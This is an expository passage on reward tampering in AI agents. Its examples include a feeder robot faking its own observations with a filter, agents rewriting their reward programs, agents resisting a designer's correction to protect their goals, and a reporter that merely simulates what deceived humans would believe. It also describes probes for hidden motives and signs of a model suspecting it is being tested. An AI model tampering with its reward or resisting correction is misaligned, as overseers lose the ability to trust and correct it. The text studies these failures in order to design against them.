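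If the robot's predictive model describes the filter correctly, green readings taken through it give no information about the feeder, and the robot's belief that the feeder is full stays at 0.5. Using the filter then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. Filling the feeder makes the robot certain that it is full, so the expected reward is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Doing nothing has an expected reward of 0.5, which is also higher than using the filter.

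The result changes if the model leaves out the filter and treats every green image as a normal lamp reading. Each green reading multiplies the odds on "full" by 4.5, so three of them raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.99. Using the filter then gives the robot 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94, more than it can get by filling the feeder.

| What the robot does | Chance that the feeder ends up full | Average reward with an accurate model | Average reward with a model that ignores the filter |
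|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| fills the feeder | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| fits the filter | 50% | 0.45 | 0.94 |

A robot that used the faulty model for everything would not plan to fit the filter, because a model that leaves out the filter also fails to predict that the images will turn green. The robot would therefore value fitting the filter at 0.45, as it would with the accurate model. But it might fit the filter by accident, receive 0.94 and learn to do it again. It might also predict images with a model that includes the filter and interpret them with the faulty one. It could then foresee both the green images and the mistaken belief it would form from them, and would fit the filter deliberately.

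### Expected belief and expected truth

The accurate model protects the robot because of a general fact about probabilities. If action a leads to observation o with probability P(o | a), the average belief in "full" after the observation is

Σₒ P(o | a) · P(full | o, a) = P(full | a).

Each term on the left is the probability that the feeder is full and the robot observes o. Adding these up over all possible observations gives the probability that the feeder is full. For one ordinary lamp reading, the sum is 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11 ≈ 0.5. Green raises the belief and red lowers it, and on average these changes cancel exactly. With the filter on, only one reading is possible, so the belief cannot change. Filling the feeder raises the average belief only because it raises the right-hand side, the probability that the feeder is full.

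A robot with this reward and an accurate model therefore ranks its options as if its reward depended on the feeder itself. The equation holds for any model, even a wrong one, that both predicts observations and interprets them. Accuracy still matters because the equation uses the average the model predicts, and if the model is wrong, the robot's actual beliefs may have a different average, as in the last column of the table.

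Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the principle with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Their equivalent of the filter is holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the fridge.

Everitt and Hutter use the principle to constrain an agent that learns from its rewards what its designers want. If such an agent treats every reward as genuine evidence, rigging its reward sensor will lead it to believe that the rigged state is valuable, and it will behave just like an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. They give the agent two sets of probabilities, one for the reward it will receive, including the effects of any tampering, and one for the reward it should expect if the signal is genuine. These can disagree. For example, a chess program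 that cannot tell which positions win can still predict with certainty that a rigged sensor will report a win. The constraint forbids any action that could lead to a state where the two sets disagree.

A similar constraint would stop the feeder robot that predicts images with one model and interprets them with another. With the filter on, the first model gives green a probability of 100% and the second gives it 55%, so the robot isn't allowed to use the filter. It can fill the feeder, because both models then give green a probability of 90%. The designer doesn't need to forbid filters, paint and photographs individually. However, the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the two sets of probabilities to agree whenever the signal is genuine, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee that.

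A reading can still be useful to the robot, even though it cannot be expected to raise the robot's belief. Suppose the robot can read the lamp once before deciding whether to fill the feeder. If it reads green, it should leave the feeder alone, which earns 0.82, compared with 0.7 for filling it. If it reads red, it should fill the feeder. On average it earns 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.7 ≈ 0.77, compared with 0.7 for filling the feeder without looking. A clear view saves the robot the effort of filling a feeder that is probably already full, and the filter would remove that advantage.

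### Rewards that are not proportional to belief

So far the reward has equaled the belief. With other formulas, the robot may gain or lose reward just by looking, even if it never uses the information.

Suppose the robot's reward equals its belief in whichever state it thinks more likely. At a belief of 0.5, the reward is 0.5. After one reading, it is 0.82 if the lamp was green and 0.89 if it was red, for an average of 0.85. The robot will therefore make an effort to look, but being sure that the feeder is empty earns it as much as being equally sure that there is food. In general, information is attractive when the reward is a convex function of the belief (one that curves upwards) and unattractive when it is a concave function (one that curves downwards).

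A reward threshold can discourage the robot from looking or encourage it to look, depending on where it is set. If the program gives a reward of 1 whenever the belief is at least 0.4, a robot that starts at 0.5 is certain to get the reward as long as it doesn't look. One reading would cut its chance of reward to 55%, so it does better by turning the camera to the wall. If the threshold is 0.8, the robot gets no reward at first and has to look to have a chance of getting any.

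It can also choose when to stop looking. With a threshold of 0.8, it could read the lamp until its belief reaches 0.8 and then cover the camera, so that no later red reading can lower it. By the principle of expected belief, the average belief must stay at 0.5, so the belief can reach 0.8 on at most 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% of visits. The robot may therefore collect its reward on more visits than the 50% on which the feeder is full. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduces the limit to about 53%.

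### Guessing a hidden variable

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, arrived at belief-based reward by thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He based this judgement on his mental model of the world, built from earlier observations. Watching a film would not disrupt the model, because he would know the events on screen were invented.

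Hibbard's agent first infers a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then applies a utility function to the states in that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where z runs over the possible sequences of hidden states. The history has to include the agent's actions. Otherwise, the agent could not take into account that it had interfered with its own observations.

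His main example is a world with three variables, s, r and v, each either on or off. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is on if exactly one of r and v was on at the previous step, except that one time in a hundred it is reversed. Without reversals, the variables either repeat a cycle of seven combinations or all stay off. The agent observes s and v, but not r. It also has a switch, a simple version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, that replaces both observations with values the agent chooses. At each step, the agent guesses whether r is on and gets a utility of 1 if it is right.

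The agent first learns a model during a training period. It can discover that a third variable exists because two on/off variables have only four combinations, too few to produce a cycle of seven. It can also discover that the switch changes only its observations. If it uses the switch for a few steps and then stops, the observed cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, so the cycle must have continued outside the agent. Hibbard argues that, after enough training, the simplest model that fits the observations will almost certainly be the true one. The utility function then identifies r in this model as the variable that the agent does not observe.

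The proof that the agent leaves the switch alone is short. Let p be the probability it assigns to r being on. Guessing "on" has an expected utility of p and guessing "off" has 1 − p, so the best guess gives

max(p, 1 − p).

This is 0.5 if the agent has no idea and approaches 1 as it becomes certain. The agent predicts from its model that if it used the switch, it could no longer observe s and v and its later guesses would be worse. False observations can't make up for this, because the agent knows that it chose them. It therefore doesn't use the switch.

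Using the switch briefly reduces the agent's accuracy only slightly. Since r is a copy of s from one step earlier, an agent with a clear view always knows r. If the agent hides s for one step, it can still infer r from older observations and will be right 99% of the time. If it leaves the switch on, its accuracy gradually falls to 50%. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives 99% as the accuracy with a clear view. This appears to be a slip, but the proof requires only that accuracy be higher with a clear view than with a blocked one.

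In a second example, the agent can see the relevant variable but has to predict its next value. The variable stays the same for four steps and then takes a new value at random. An agent that sees the variable clearly predicts three out of every four values correctly and has a 50% chance of predicting the other, so its average utility is 0.875. If it keeps replacing its observations, the average falls to 0.5.

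Hibbard concludes that, in general, agents with model-based utility functions have to keep observing the world because they need accurate estimates of its state. But the agents in these examples can't affect the hidden variables and can only guess them. Their expected reward for guessing is max(p, 1 − p), the same convex reward that made the feeder robot want to look without caring about the food. A robot whose reward equals its belief in "full" has a different reason to avoid the filter. It can't expect false images to raise that belief, and it values a clear view only if what it sees might change what it does.

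Hibbard also points out that the argument does not apply in a deterministic world. Once an agent has learned an accurate model of such a world, it can predict everything without looking, so it gains nothing from further observations. It has no reason to fake them either, but it would switch its camera off to save even a little effort or power. Hibbard answers in his 2015 book that the real universe is fundamentally random. However, some facts are stable enough for the problem to remain. For example, a robot that has filled and locked a feeder may have no further use for the lamp.

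Hibbard acknowledges that the demonstration's two examples don't prove that any broad class of agents will leave their observations alone. The demonstration also depends on an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, answers that an inaccurate model would cause simpler and more serious failures, such as an agent shooting itself because it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. But unlike errors of that kind, which reduce the agent's reward, overlooking the filter increases the robot's reward, so a robot that learns by trial and error is likely to repeat the mistake.

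### When the predictive model changes

An agent's predictive model may change because its designers train it further or because the agent tampers with it. Everitt and colleagues show that such a change can alter a belief-based reward even when the agent's belief stays the same. A model might store its belief about two possible states as a pair of numbers. One model could represent 90% confidence in the first state as (0.9, 0.1), and another could represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program that returns the first number would give 0.9 with the first model and 0.1 with the second. If retraining reversed the numbers, a robot that had been filling feeders would start to empty them.

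The agent could also exploit such a change. Suppose the feeder robot can edit its model, at a penalty of 0.05, so that it always believes the feeder is full. If it scores this plan by the belief it will hold afterwards, the plan is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, more than the 0.7 for filling the feeder. If it uses its present model, the plan is worth 0.45, because that model predicts the edit will leave the feeder as it is. The robot therefore has to judge future states by its present model, even when a plan would change that model.

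The agent also has to assume something about how it will choose its later actions. It can take into account that a changed model would lead it to choose differently. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (their Claim 8), because a later version with a different model might work against what the agent now wants. Alternatively, an agent can plan as if it will use its present model to choose all its future actions. Such an agent has no instrumental goal to change or protect the model (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Claim 9 also requires the agent to assume that its later versions will not treat their own models as evidence about the world.

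Even if Claim 8 holds, the agent can still learn by updating its beliefs with its current model, but improving the model itself is harder to justify from its point of view. Hibbard, discussing a similar result, explains that an agent cannot use its current model to predict that another would be more accurate. It can find this out only by comparing both models with past observations. In his framework, revising the model is therefore built into the agent rather than an action it chooses. An agent that anticipates these revisions might still try to prevent them.

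Claim 9 does not guarantee that the agent will do its task. The agent may gain reward by entering belief states that the reward program misinterprets. The agent's beliefs also have to represent the facts that matter to the task. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the food in the feeder only if the food sometimes affects what the robot observes. If the feeder never opened, a model in which the filter fills the feeder and makes the lamp reliable would predict the images as well as a model in which the filter only turns the images green.

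Everitt and colleagues' grid with fake diamonds meets this condition. The agent has a clear view at first and can restore it later by adding a fifth fake object, which removes all the fakes. The positions of the real diamonds therefore affect what the agent may see in future, so a good predictive model has to keep track of them. The designer can also encourage the agent to gather evidence by setting a high threshold for reward, so that the agent is rewarded only when its beliefs clearly indicate that it has completed the task. The agent then has to look, and if its model is accurate, it will only occasionally be rewarded by mistake.

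### Using the history instead

An agent works out its beliefs from its history of actions and observations, so they contain no information that the history lacks. A reward program with the whole history could do the same calculation and give the same reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can.

The program is hard to write. To reward only one fixed course of action, such as moving up one square in the diamond grid, then right, and then stopping, the designer must already have solved the task. A more useful program would have to recognise success in histories the designer had not foreseen, so it would need some way to interpret observations. With a belief-based reward, the agent has already interpreted them, because it needs a summary of its history to plan.

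A program with its own method of interpretation has the advantage that retraining the agent's model does not change what the program rewards. But the program also doesn't benefit when the agent's model improves. Everitt and colleagues leave to future experiments the question of which kind of reward is easier to design or train. They suggest that the best reward functions may use both the history and the agent's beliefs.

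### Judging plans by the current reward function

Neither approach protects the reward program itself. Suppose the feeder robot can give up 0.05 in reward to rewrite the program so that it outputs 1,000 whatever the robot believes. The robot can then know that the feeder is empty and still receive the full reward. A history-based program can't prevent this by penalising the change, because it no longer runs once the robot has replaced it.

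The rats with electrodes were in a similar position. FitzGerald and colleagues suggested that stimulation creates a false belief about success, but if the current acts directly on the reward mechanism, the rat doesn't need that belief to find it rewarding. Knowing that there was no food behind the pedal would not have made the current less rewarding. Everitt and colleagues classify the electrode as reward-function tampering for this reason.

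Their remedy is again to judge the future by what the agent has now, but this time it applies to the reward function. Let Rₜ be the reward function in operation at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. A standard agent choosing an action at time k tries to maximise the expected value of the first of these sums, and the redesigned agent tries to maximise the second:

Σₜ Rₜ(sₜ)  or  Σₜ Rₖ(sₜ).

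The two sums differ only in the subscript on R. The robot can increase the first sum by changing later reward functions, but the second uses the function it has at time k, which its later actions cannot affect. Rewriting the program is worth 1,000 − 0.05 = 999.95 under the first sum but only 0.45 under the second, because the chance of food in the feeder is still 50%. A robot using the second sum therefore fills the feeder instead. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea of using the current reward function to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used it in his design for the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code.

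*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) compares the standard agent, which predicts what rewards it will receive, with the redesigned agent, which predicts what will happen and then applies its current reward function to the prediction. The redesigned agent needs a model that can predict events separately from rewards. Many reinforcement learning systems have no such model because they learn directly how much reward each action tends to bring, and Everitt and Hutter knew of no way to apply the redesign to these systems.

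If the current program rewards green images, the robot still has a reason to fit the filter. To deal with both kinds of tampering, the designer has to combine this remedy with a reward based on beliefs or on the history.

Hibbard gives a human example of judging a future by one's present concerns. He says he avoids becoming addicted to methamphetamine because he can foresee that he would stop caring about his health and family. He might be satisfied with his life once addicted, but he makes the decision now, while he still cares about his health and family.

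### Protecting a reward function or allowing corrections

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function may act to preserve that function, because it would pursue something else if the function changed. This makes it less likely to tamper with the function, but also gives it a reason to resist correction.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with another grid. The designer wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward program mistakenly pays for rocks instead. A user in the grid will correct the program if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on special squares that change what the program pays for. Everitt and colleagues work out the best behaviour for three kinds of agent:

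| How the agent judges its plans | What it does | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| by the reward it will receive | makes the program pay for both rocks and diamonds | both |
| by the current program, allowing for the effect of changes on its later choices | avoids the user and the special squares | rocks |
| by the current program, ignoring that effect | neither avoids the user nor uses the special squares | diamonds |

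The third agent does what the designer wanted, even though it starts out planning to collect rocks and wrongly expects that meeting the user will not change its plans. It has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out, so the correction depends on the user being able to reach it.

These results also require the reward function to affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it would cooperate. For the agent that anticipates changes, the reward function must also carry no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the function rewards states of the world and does not reward or punish changes to itself.

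An earlier analysis favours the agent that anticipates changes. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets the program type a command, instead of a move, that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They conclude that being able to make such changes is harmless only if the agent judges the future by its current utility function and foresees how the changes would affect its behaviour. An agent that ignores those effects has no motive either to type the command or to avoid typing it.

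Hibbard had already proved that an agent with both properties will not change its utility function, provided that it changes itself only when the change is a definite improvement and stays the same in a tie. Without that condition, the proof shows only that keeping the function is one of the best options. The 2016 paper proves the stronger result that all optimal behaviour by such an agent leaves its goals essentially unchanged.

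The two analyses differ because they address different dangers. An agent that foresees the effects of changes to its reward function will protect it from hackers and from its own mistakes, but also from a designer who has found an error. An agent that ignores those effects will accept the designer's correction, but may also fail to prevent accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice depends on which danger matters more. If the first version of the reward function is likely to contain mistakes, the agent that accepts corrections seems safer, since a designer can add other protections against hackers and accidents.

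The same conflict arises when an agent gets its reward from people's judgements. Hibbard considers an agent that tries to bring about futures that people will value highly. It could succeed by altering people, for instance through brain surgery, so that they approve of anything. He proposes that the agent judge each future by people's current values. But values also change for good reasons, and he doesn't want future generations to live under the prejudices of the past. He therefore requires the agent to update its account of human values from time to time, whether or not its current account favours doing so. He recognises that an agent maximising its current utility function may try to prevent these updates.

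Everitt and colleagues discuss avoiding this conflict by treating the user's intended reward function as a hidden state. The agent then has beliefs about what the user wants instead of a program to preserve or rewrite, and the user's feedback is evidence. The principle of expected belief applies to the user's wishes as it did to the feeder. If the agent models the feedback accurately, it cannot expect to convince itself that the user wants something easier. Under conditions similar to those for the other results, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for the feedback is making it more informative.

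An agent with this goal can still cause harm, for example by forcefully interrogating the user. The agent also needs a model of how feedback relates to what the user wants. The designer has to specify this model, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the model from experience alone. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. This is like the feeder robot's problem with the filter, except that the error is about the user instead of the camera.

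For agents that do have a reward program, Everitt and colleagues combine the remedies. At each step, the agent uses its current model to predict the beliefs each plan would produce, and its current reward function to score those beliefs. It ignores how changes to the model or reward function would affect its later choices. Under the paper's assumptions, this agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with the reward function or its inputs. Everitt and colleagues provide pseudocode for the main components, but they leave it to later work to build practical versions and test them where tampering is possible.

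## Finding the intended state inside a learned model

A program that rewards the feeder robot for its belief that the feeder is full has to find that belief inside the robot's predictive model. This is easy if the designer built the model and gave it a variable for the feeder's contents. But if the robot learns its model from camera images, no variable is labelled as the feeder's contents, and the designer has to write the reward program before the model exists. Everitt and colleagues note that the belief state may be the internal state of a recurrent network, which is a long list of unlabelled numbers.

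### Matching a description to the model

Hibbard proposed defining the agent's utility function with a specification, a description that a program later matches to some structure in the learned model. The specification could include text, pictures, sounds or tables of numbers. For example, to reward a robot when a man called John Smith is healthy, a designer might supply his name, address and photographs. The program would then have to find the parts of the model that represent him and his health.

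Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designer knows in advance. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can program the model and the utility function together. In the physical world, the designer knows that there are people, buildings and pollutants but cannot program a full model of them, so the utility function needs specifications. In the third case, the designer knows nothing about the environment and so has nothing to specify. Hibbard argues that other kinds of goal do no better in that case, because defining a goal in terms of observations requires knowing which observations are good, and relying on a reward signal from the environment requires knowing that the signal is accurate.

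In Hibbard's example of an agent that guesses a hidden variable, the specification was "the environment variable that the agent does not observe". This worked because the learned model had exactly one such variable. If the model had none, the agent would fail or have to keep learning in the hope of finding a match. The specification would be ambiguous if the model had two.

A better model can create this ambiguity. Suppose the designer describes a full feeder as "the hidden condition that makes the camera show mostly green". If the robot's model doesn't include filters, only food in the feeder fits this description. Once the robot learns about filters, a green filter on the camera fits too. Hibbard expects designers to write specifications that are detailed and flexible enough to handle this, but he assumes that a matching algorithm exists and does not supply one. He also accepts that the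 match may change as the agent keeps learning.

The program has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, however it does the matching. Everitt and colleagues see some reason for optimism. If the agent has no incentive to alter its predictive model (their Claim 9), the relationship between the world and its beliefs stays stable, so the beliefs are at least interpretable in principle.

But if no observation could ever reveal the food, a model can learn to predict observations without representing it, so even a perfect matching algorithm may find nothing in the model that corresponds to food.

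### When a concept disappears

An observation-based reward does not have this problem, because the camera produces the same kind of image whatever model the robot uses to interpret it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) acknowledges this advantage but finds such rewards unsatisfactory, because they are only a proxy for the effects on the world that an agent's builders care about.

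De Blanc considers agents whose goals refer to the contents of their models. Suppose an agent has learned classical physics and its goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model then replaces the classical one, the new model may contain no atoms as distinct objects, in which case the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

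His solution is to translate the new states back into the old ones. A translation φ gives, for each new state s′, a probability for each old state s. The agent can then value the new state by

U(s′) = Σₛ φ(s | s′) · U(s),

where U(s) is the utility of the old state. To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a translation in the other direction. The agent should be able to translate its state into the other model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as if it had never switched models. The two models should also predict similar observations. A search program adjusts both translations to make the mismatches as small as possible.

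He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second square to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It divided the middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If its goal had been the old third square, it would now value the fourth square at 1 and the middle one at about 0.5, a compromise its designers may or may not have wanted.

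The method relies on the two models having a similar structure. De Blanc calls it ad hoc, and the search becomes impractical for large models. The only criterion for a translation is how well it preserves predictions, so the method may merge two states that differ in value but have the same observable consequences.

### What people's values refer to

Human values raise the same difficulty, according to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he argues that people's values apply to variables in their own models of the world, not to the world itself. The world consisted of quantum fields long before anyone's model included them, so quantum fields can't be the input to a human value function.

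The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that a person could defer to an AI system with better probabilities, as long as it used the person's function from worlds to values. Wentworth replied that an agent can apply such a function only to its model, and that the model's variables need not correspond to anything in the world. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, a person's variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model. Sometimes there is a good match even though the person's theory is wrong. An eighteenth-century chemist who wanted "dephlogisticated air" would have been content with oxygen, although phlogiston does not exist. A match is harder to find for someone who wants to please a ghost.

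Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains a concept from its own model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent's model has a hidden variable that explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that the two are independent once its value is known. Alice can guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, if and only if X₁ alone and X₂ alone each determine her variable.

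The "only if" part holds because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since each trivially explains what the two have in common. Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Conversely, if Alice's variable can be recovered from each of them, it is something they have in common, so Bob's variable must account for it. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

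Temperature is one of their examples. In a gas at equilibrium, widely separated portions have the same temperature, but their detailed states are otherwise independent. The agent in de Blanc's example might therefore find temperature in its new model even if it could not find atoms.

Suppose Alice and Bob each see two batches of 20 lamp readings from the same feeder. Whether the feeder is full explains everything the batches have in common, and guessing this from either batch alone would be wrong on fewer than one visit in 10,000. Bob's model must therefore contain the distinction between full and not full almost exactly. This isn't guaranteed with one reading per batch, because a single reading leaves too much doubt about whether the feeder is full.

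The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not how to find it or whether the shared concept is the one the designer had in mind. The 20 readings identify whatever separates mostly green lamps from mostly red ones, and only further evidence could connect that to food. For models that combine features linearly, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) requires a translation to match both the features and a person's beliefs about them. This requirement becomes tricky when the person has been deceived.

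### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) concentrates on that case, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor uses a camera's images so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos they like. Some of those actions may protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

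If the predictor correctly predicts the false image, something in it must represent the tampering. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center proposed adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer, including obvious attempts at tampering.

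At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and expresses it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| the diamond stays | the diamond | "safe" | "safe" |
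| a thief takes it in plain view | an empty pedestal | "gone" | "gone" |
| a thief takes it and fakes the image | the diamond | "gone" | "safe" |

People cannot correctly label tampering they cannot detect, so the two reporters fit the training data equally well. If people sometimes mislabel the simple cases, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces their mistakes.

A human simulator would defeat the purpose of belief-based reward. Suppose the program that rewards the feeder robot was trained on labels from people who did not know about filters. The robot would then gain more from fitting the filter than from filling the feeder, even if its own model were accurate, because it could foresee what those people would believe.

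Even a direct translator can report only what the predictor represents. If a thief permanently fakes the image, the predictor has to represent the fake to predict the video, but keeping track of the diamond may not help it do so. The reporter might then be able to answer "Does the camera show the real room?" but not "Where is the diamond?" The first answer may be enough for choosing plans, since people can reject any plan that leads to a faked image.

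Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make training prefer the direct translator. One is to penalise complexity, since a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a way to express the relevant concepts. But the translation gets longer as the predictor gets larger and stranger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the human simulator becomes simpler.

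Another approach is to penalise a reporter for using information that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that relies on it would be penalised more than one that reads the diamond's state directly. But this can fail if a thief first rigs the camera so that no one will ever notice a theft. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the thief takes it. A reporter that uses whichever result comes first would answer "safe" too early, and would be penalised less than one that uses the later result.

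The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that attracted 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. It groups about 90% of the proposals into families and gives a counterexample to each family. For example, one family would require the reporter's answers to change only slightly when the predictor's internal state changes slightly. This fails if the predictor stores facts as sentences, because adding "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes.

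Each of these counterexamples describes a possible predictor for which a method would fail. The researchers count it however unlikely that predictor is, because they were looking for a method that works in the worst case. They note that even some simple approaches remain largely untested. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary networks cause the same problem.

### Reading real networks

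Researchers can look for a network's internal knowledge in its activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. A common tool is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict some known fact. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers from "quirky" language models that gave wrong ones.

However, some of this knowledge may be recoverable from a model's output without a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* (2026) compares probes with the difference between the scores a model gives to the words "yes" and "no". This difference alone scored between 0.887 and 0.980 at ranking valid answers above invalid ones. A probe added 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models mostly ranked the answers well but put the boundary between "yes" and "no" in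 the wrong place. Moving this boundary, a single number, raised performance from 50% to 81% for the smaller model and from 85% to 94% for the larger one.

That test used questions with exact labels, and the models had not been trained to conceal anything. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third gave advice that fitted the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret with help from various tools.

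Tools that read the activations consistently improved the guesses, but the methods that performed best in all three settings did not use the model's internals. One of them was to begin the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and let the model continue. So these models' activations contained readable traces of the secrets, but there were easier ways to learn the secrets. Such methods might not work on a vault's predictor, since nobody has trained it to discuss the diamond.

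Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a reader of model activations without labels. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations, up from 30–40% before this stage of training.

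The researchers edited one of the texts to check whether the texts describe something the model uses. When a model was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the text's references to rabbits into references to mice, converted the edited text back into an activation and used it to steer the model. This succeeded about half the time. The texts usually get the theme right, but they also contain false details, such as the name of a king who isn't in the original passage.

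The method had some success in finding what models left unsaid. AI Beat (2026) reports that auditors using it identified a model's implanted hidden motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% using other methods. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the texts indicated that Claude suspected a test in 16% of trials that invited destructive actions and 26% of programming problems, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found fewer such indications when they made the tests more realistic. These differences are in the expected direction, but they can't show how often the texts were wrong, because nobody has an independent record of what the model believed.

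Training a reporter to help another model reconstruct the predictor's activations was also one of the most common ideas in the Alignment Research Center's contest. The center objected that the two models could develop a code, passing information through wording or arbitrary details that mean something else to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective does not require the text to be readable or even related to the activation's content. They rely on starting with a model that already writes summaries and penalizing it for drifting too far from that starting point. This has worked well enough to produce useful clues, but a reward program requires a much higher standard.

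Further training can also make an activation reader worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Further training on activations from models with secret words could leave the reader unable to detect particular concepts. This failure matters more if the reader determines the reward, because an agent that maximises reward would gain from any harmful plan that the reader fails to recognise.

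### How a brain could attach value to "my mother"

A version of the designer's problem also arises in brains. Genes can build circuits that respond to hunger, warmth or nausea, but they cannot specify which neurons will represent an infant's mother, because those neurons acquire that role through experience. Hibbard thought it reasonable to assume that people learn models and then link structures in those models, such as the representation of their mother, to their motivations, but he did not propose a mechanism or offer evidence.

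In the proposal with the most experimental support, the arrival of milk or warmth sets off an inborn signal, which triggers a general learning rule. The rule strengthens connections from whichever neurons were recently active. If some of them represent the mother, she gains value wherever they are, so the brain does not have to search for the concept. Temporal-difference learning works like this when it divides a correction among possible states according to their probabilities.

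The flavour preferences that mice learned in Grove and colleagues' thirst experiments are strong evidence that an inborn signal can give value to something arbitrary, since no inborn circuit could have encoded in advance which flavour would come with water. But a flavour is much simpler than a person, and a rule that gives value to whatever was active at the time may also give it to a blanket or a lullaby.

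Inborn wiring can reduce such mistakes by limiting what each signal can train. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes nausea, but they do not easily learn to link a sound with nausea or a taste with a shock. This may be because the circuits for nausea receive plenty of information about taste and little about sound. Timing also seems to help. Nausea creates an aversion to tastes from a few hours earlier, and neurons in the insular cortex, which processes taste, carry a molecular mark for several hours after they fire. These findings are good evidence that learning has built-in limits, but they only narrow the candidates to one sense and one period of time, which leaves many concepts to choose from.

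The brain might also translate its concepts into signals that inborn circuits can use. In this proposal, separate predictors receive input from the cortex, and each learns to forecast one event that the inborn circuits already detect, such as food, pain or warmth. The inborn circuits respond to these forecasts, so they never need to locate the concept of a mother. If that concept changes as the child learns more, the predictors can adjust because they keep learning from actual milk and warmth. This would partly resolve de Blanc's crisis.

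The evidence for this proposal is less direct. Mamaligas and colleagues induced artificial hunger and found that it strengthened dopamine responses only to food cues, so the brain must keep some record of which need a cue serves. Separate forecasts would keep such a record, but a single value function that took hunger as an input could produce the same result.

Inborn detectors are the closest biological counterpart to Hibbard's specifications. Newly hatched goslings follow the first suitable moving thing they see, which is usually their mother but can be a person. A crude inborn description seems to select the target, and learning fills in the details, so the goslings can follow the wrong thing if it matches the description. This behaviour is well established in goslings, but it is weaker evidence about human infants, who take months to form an attachment.

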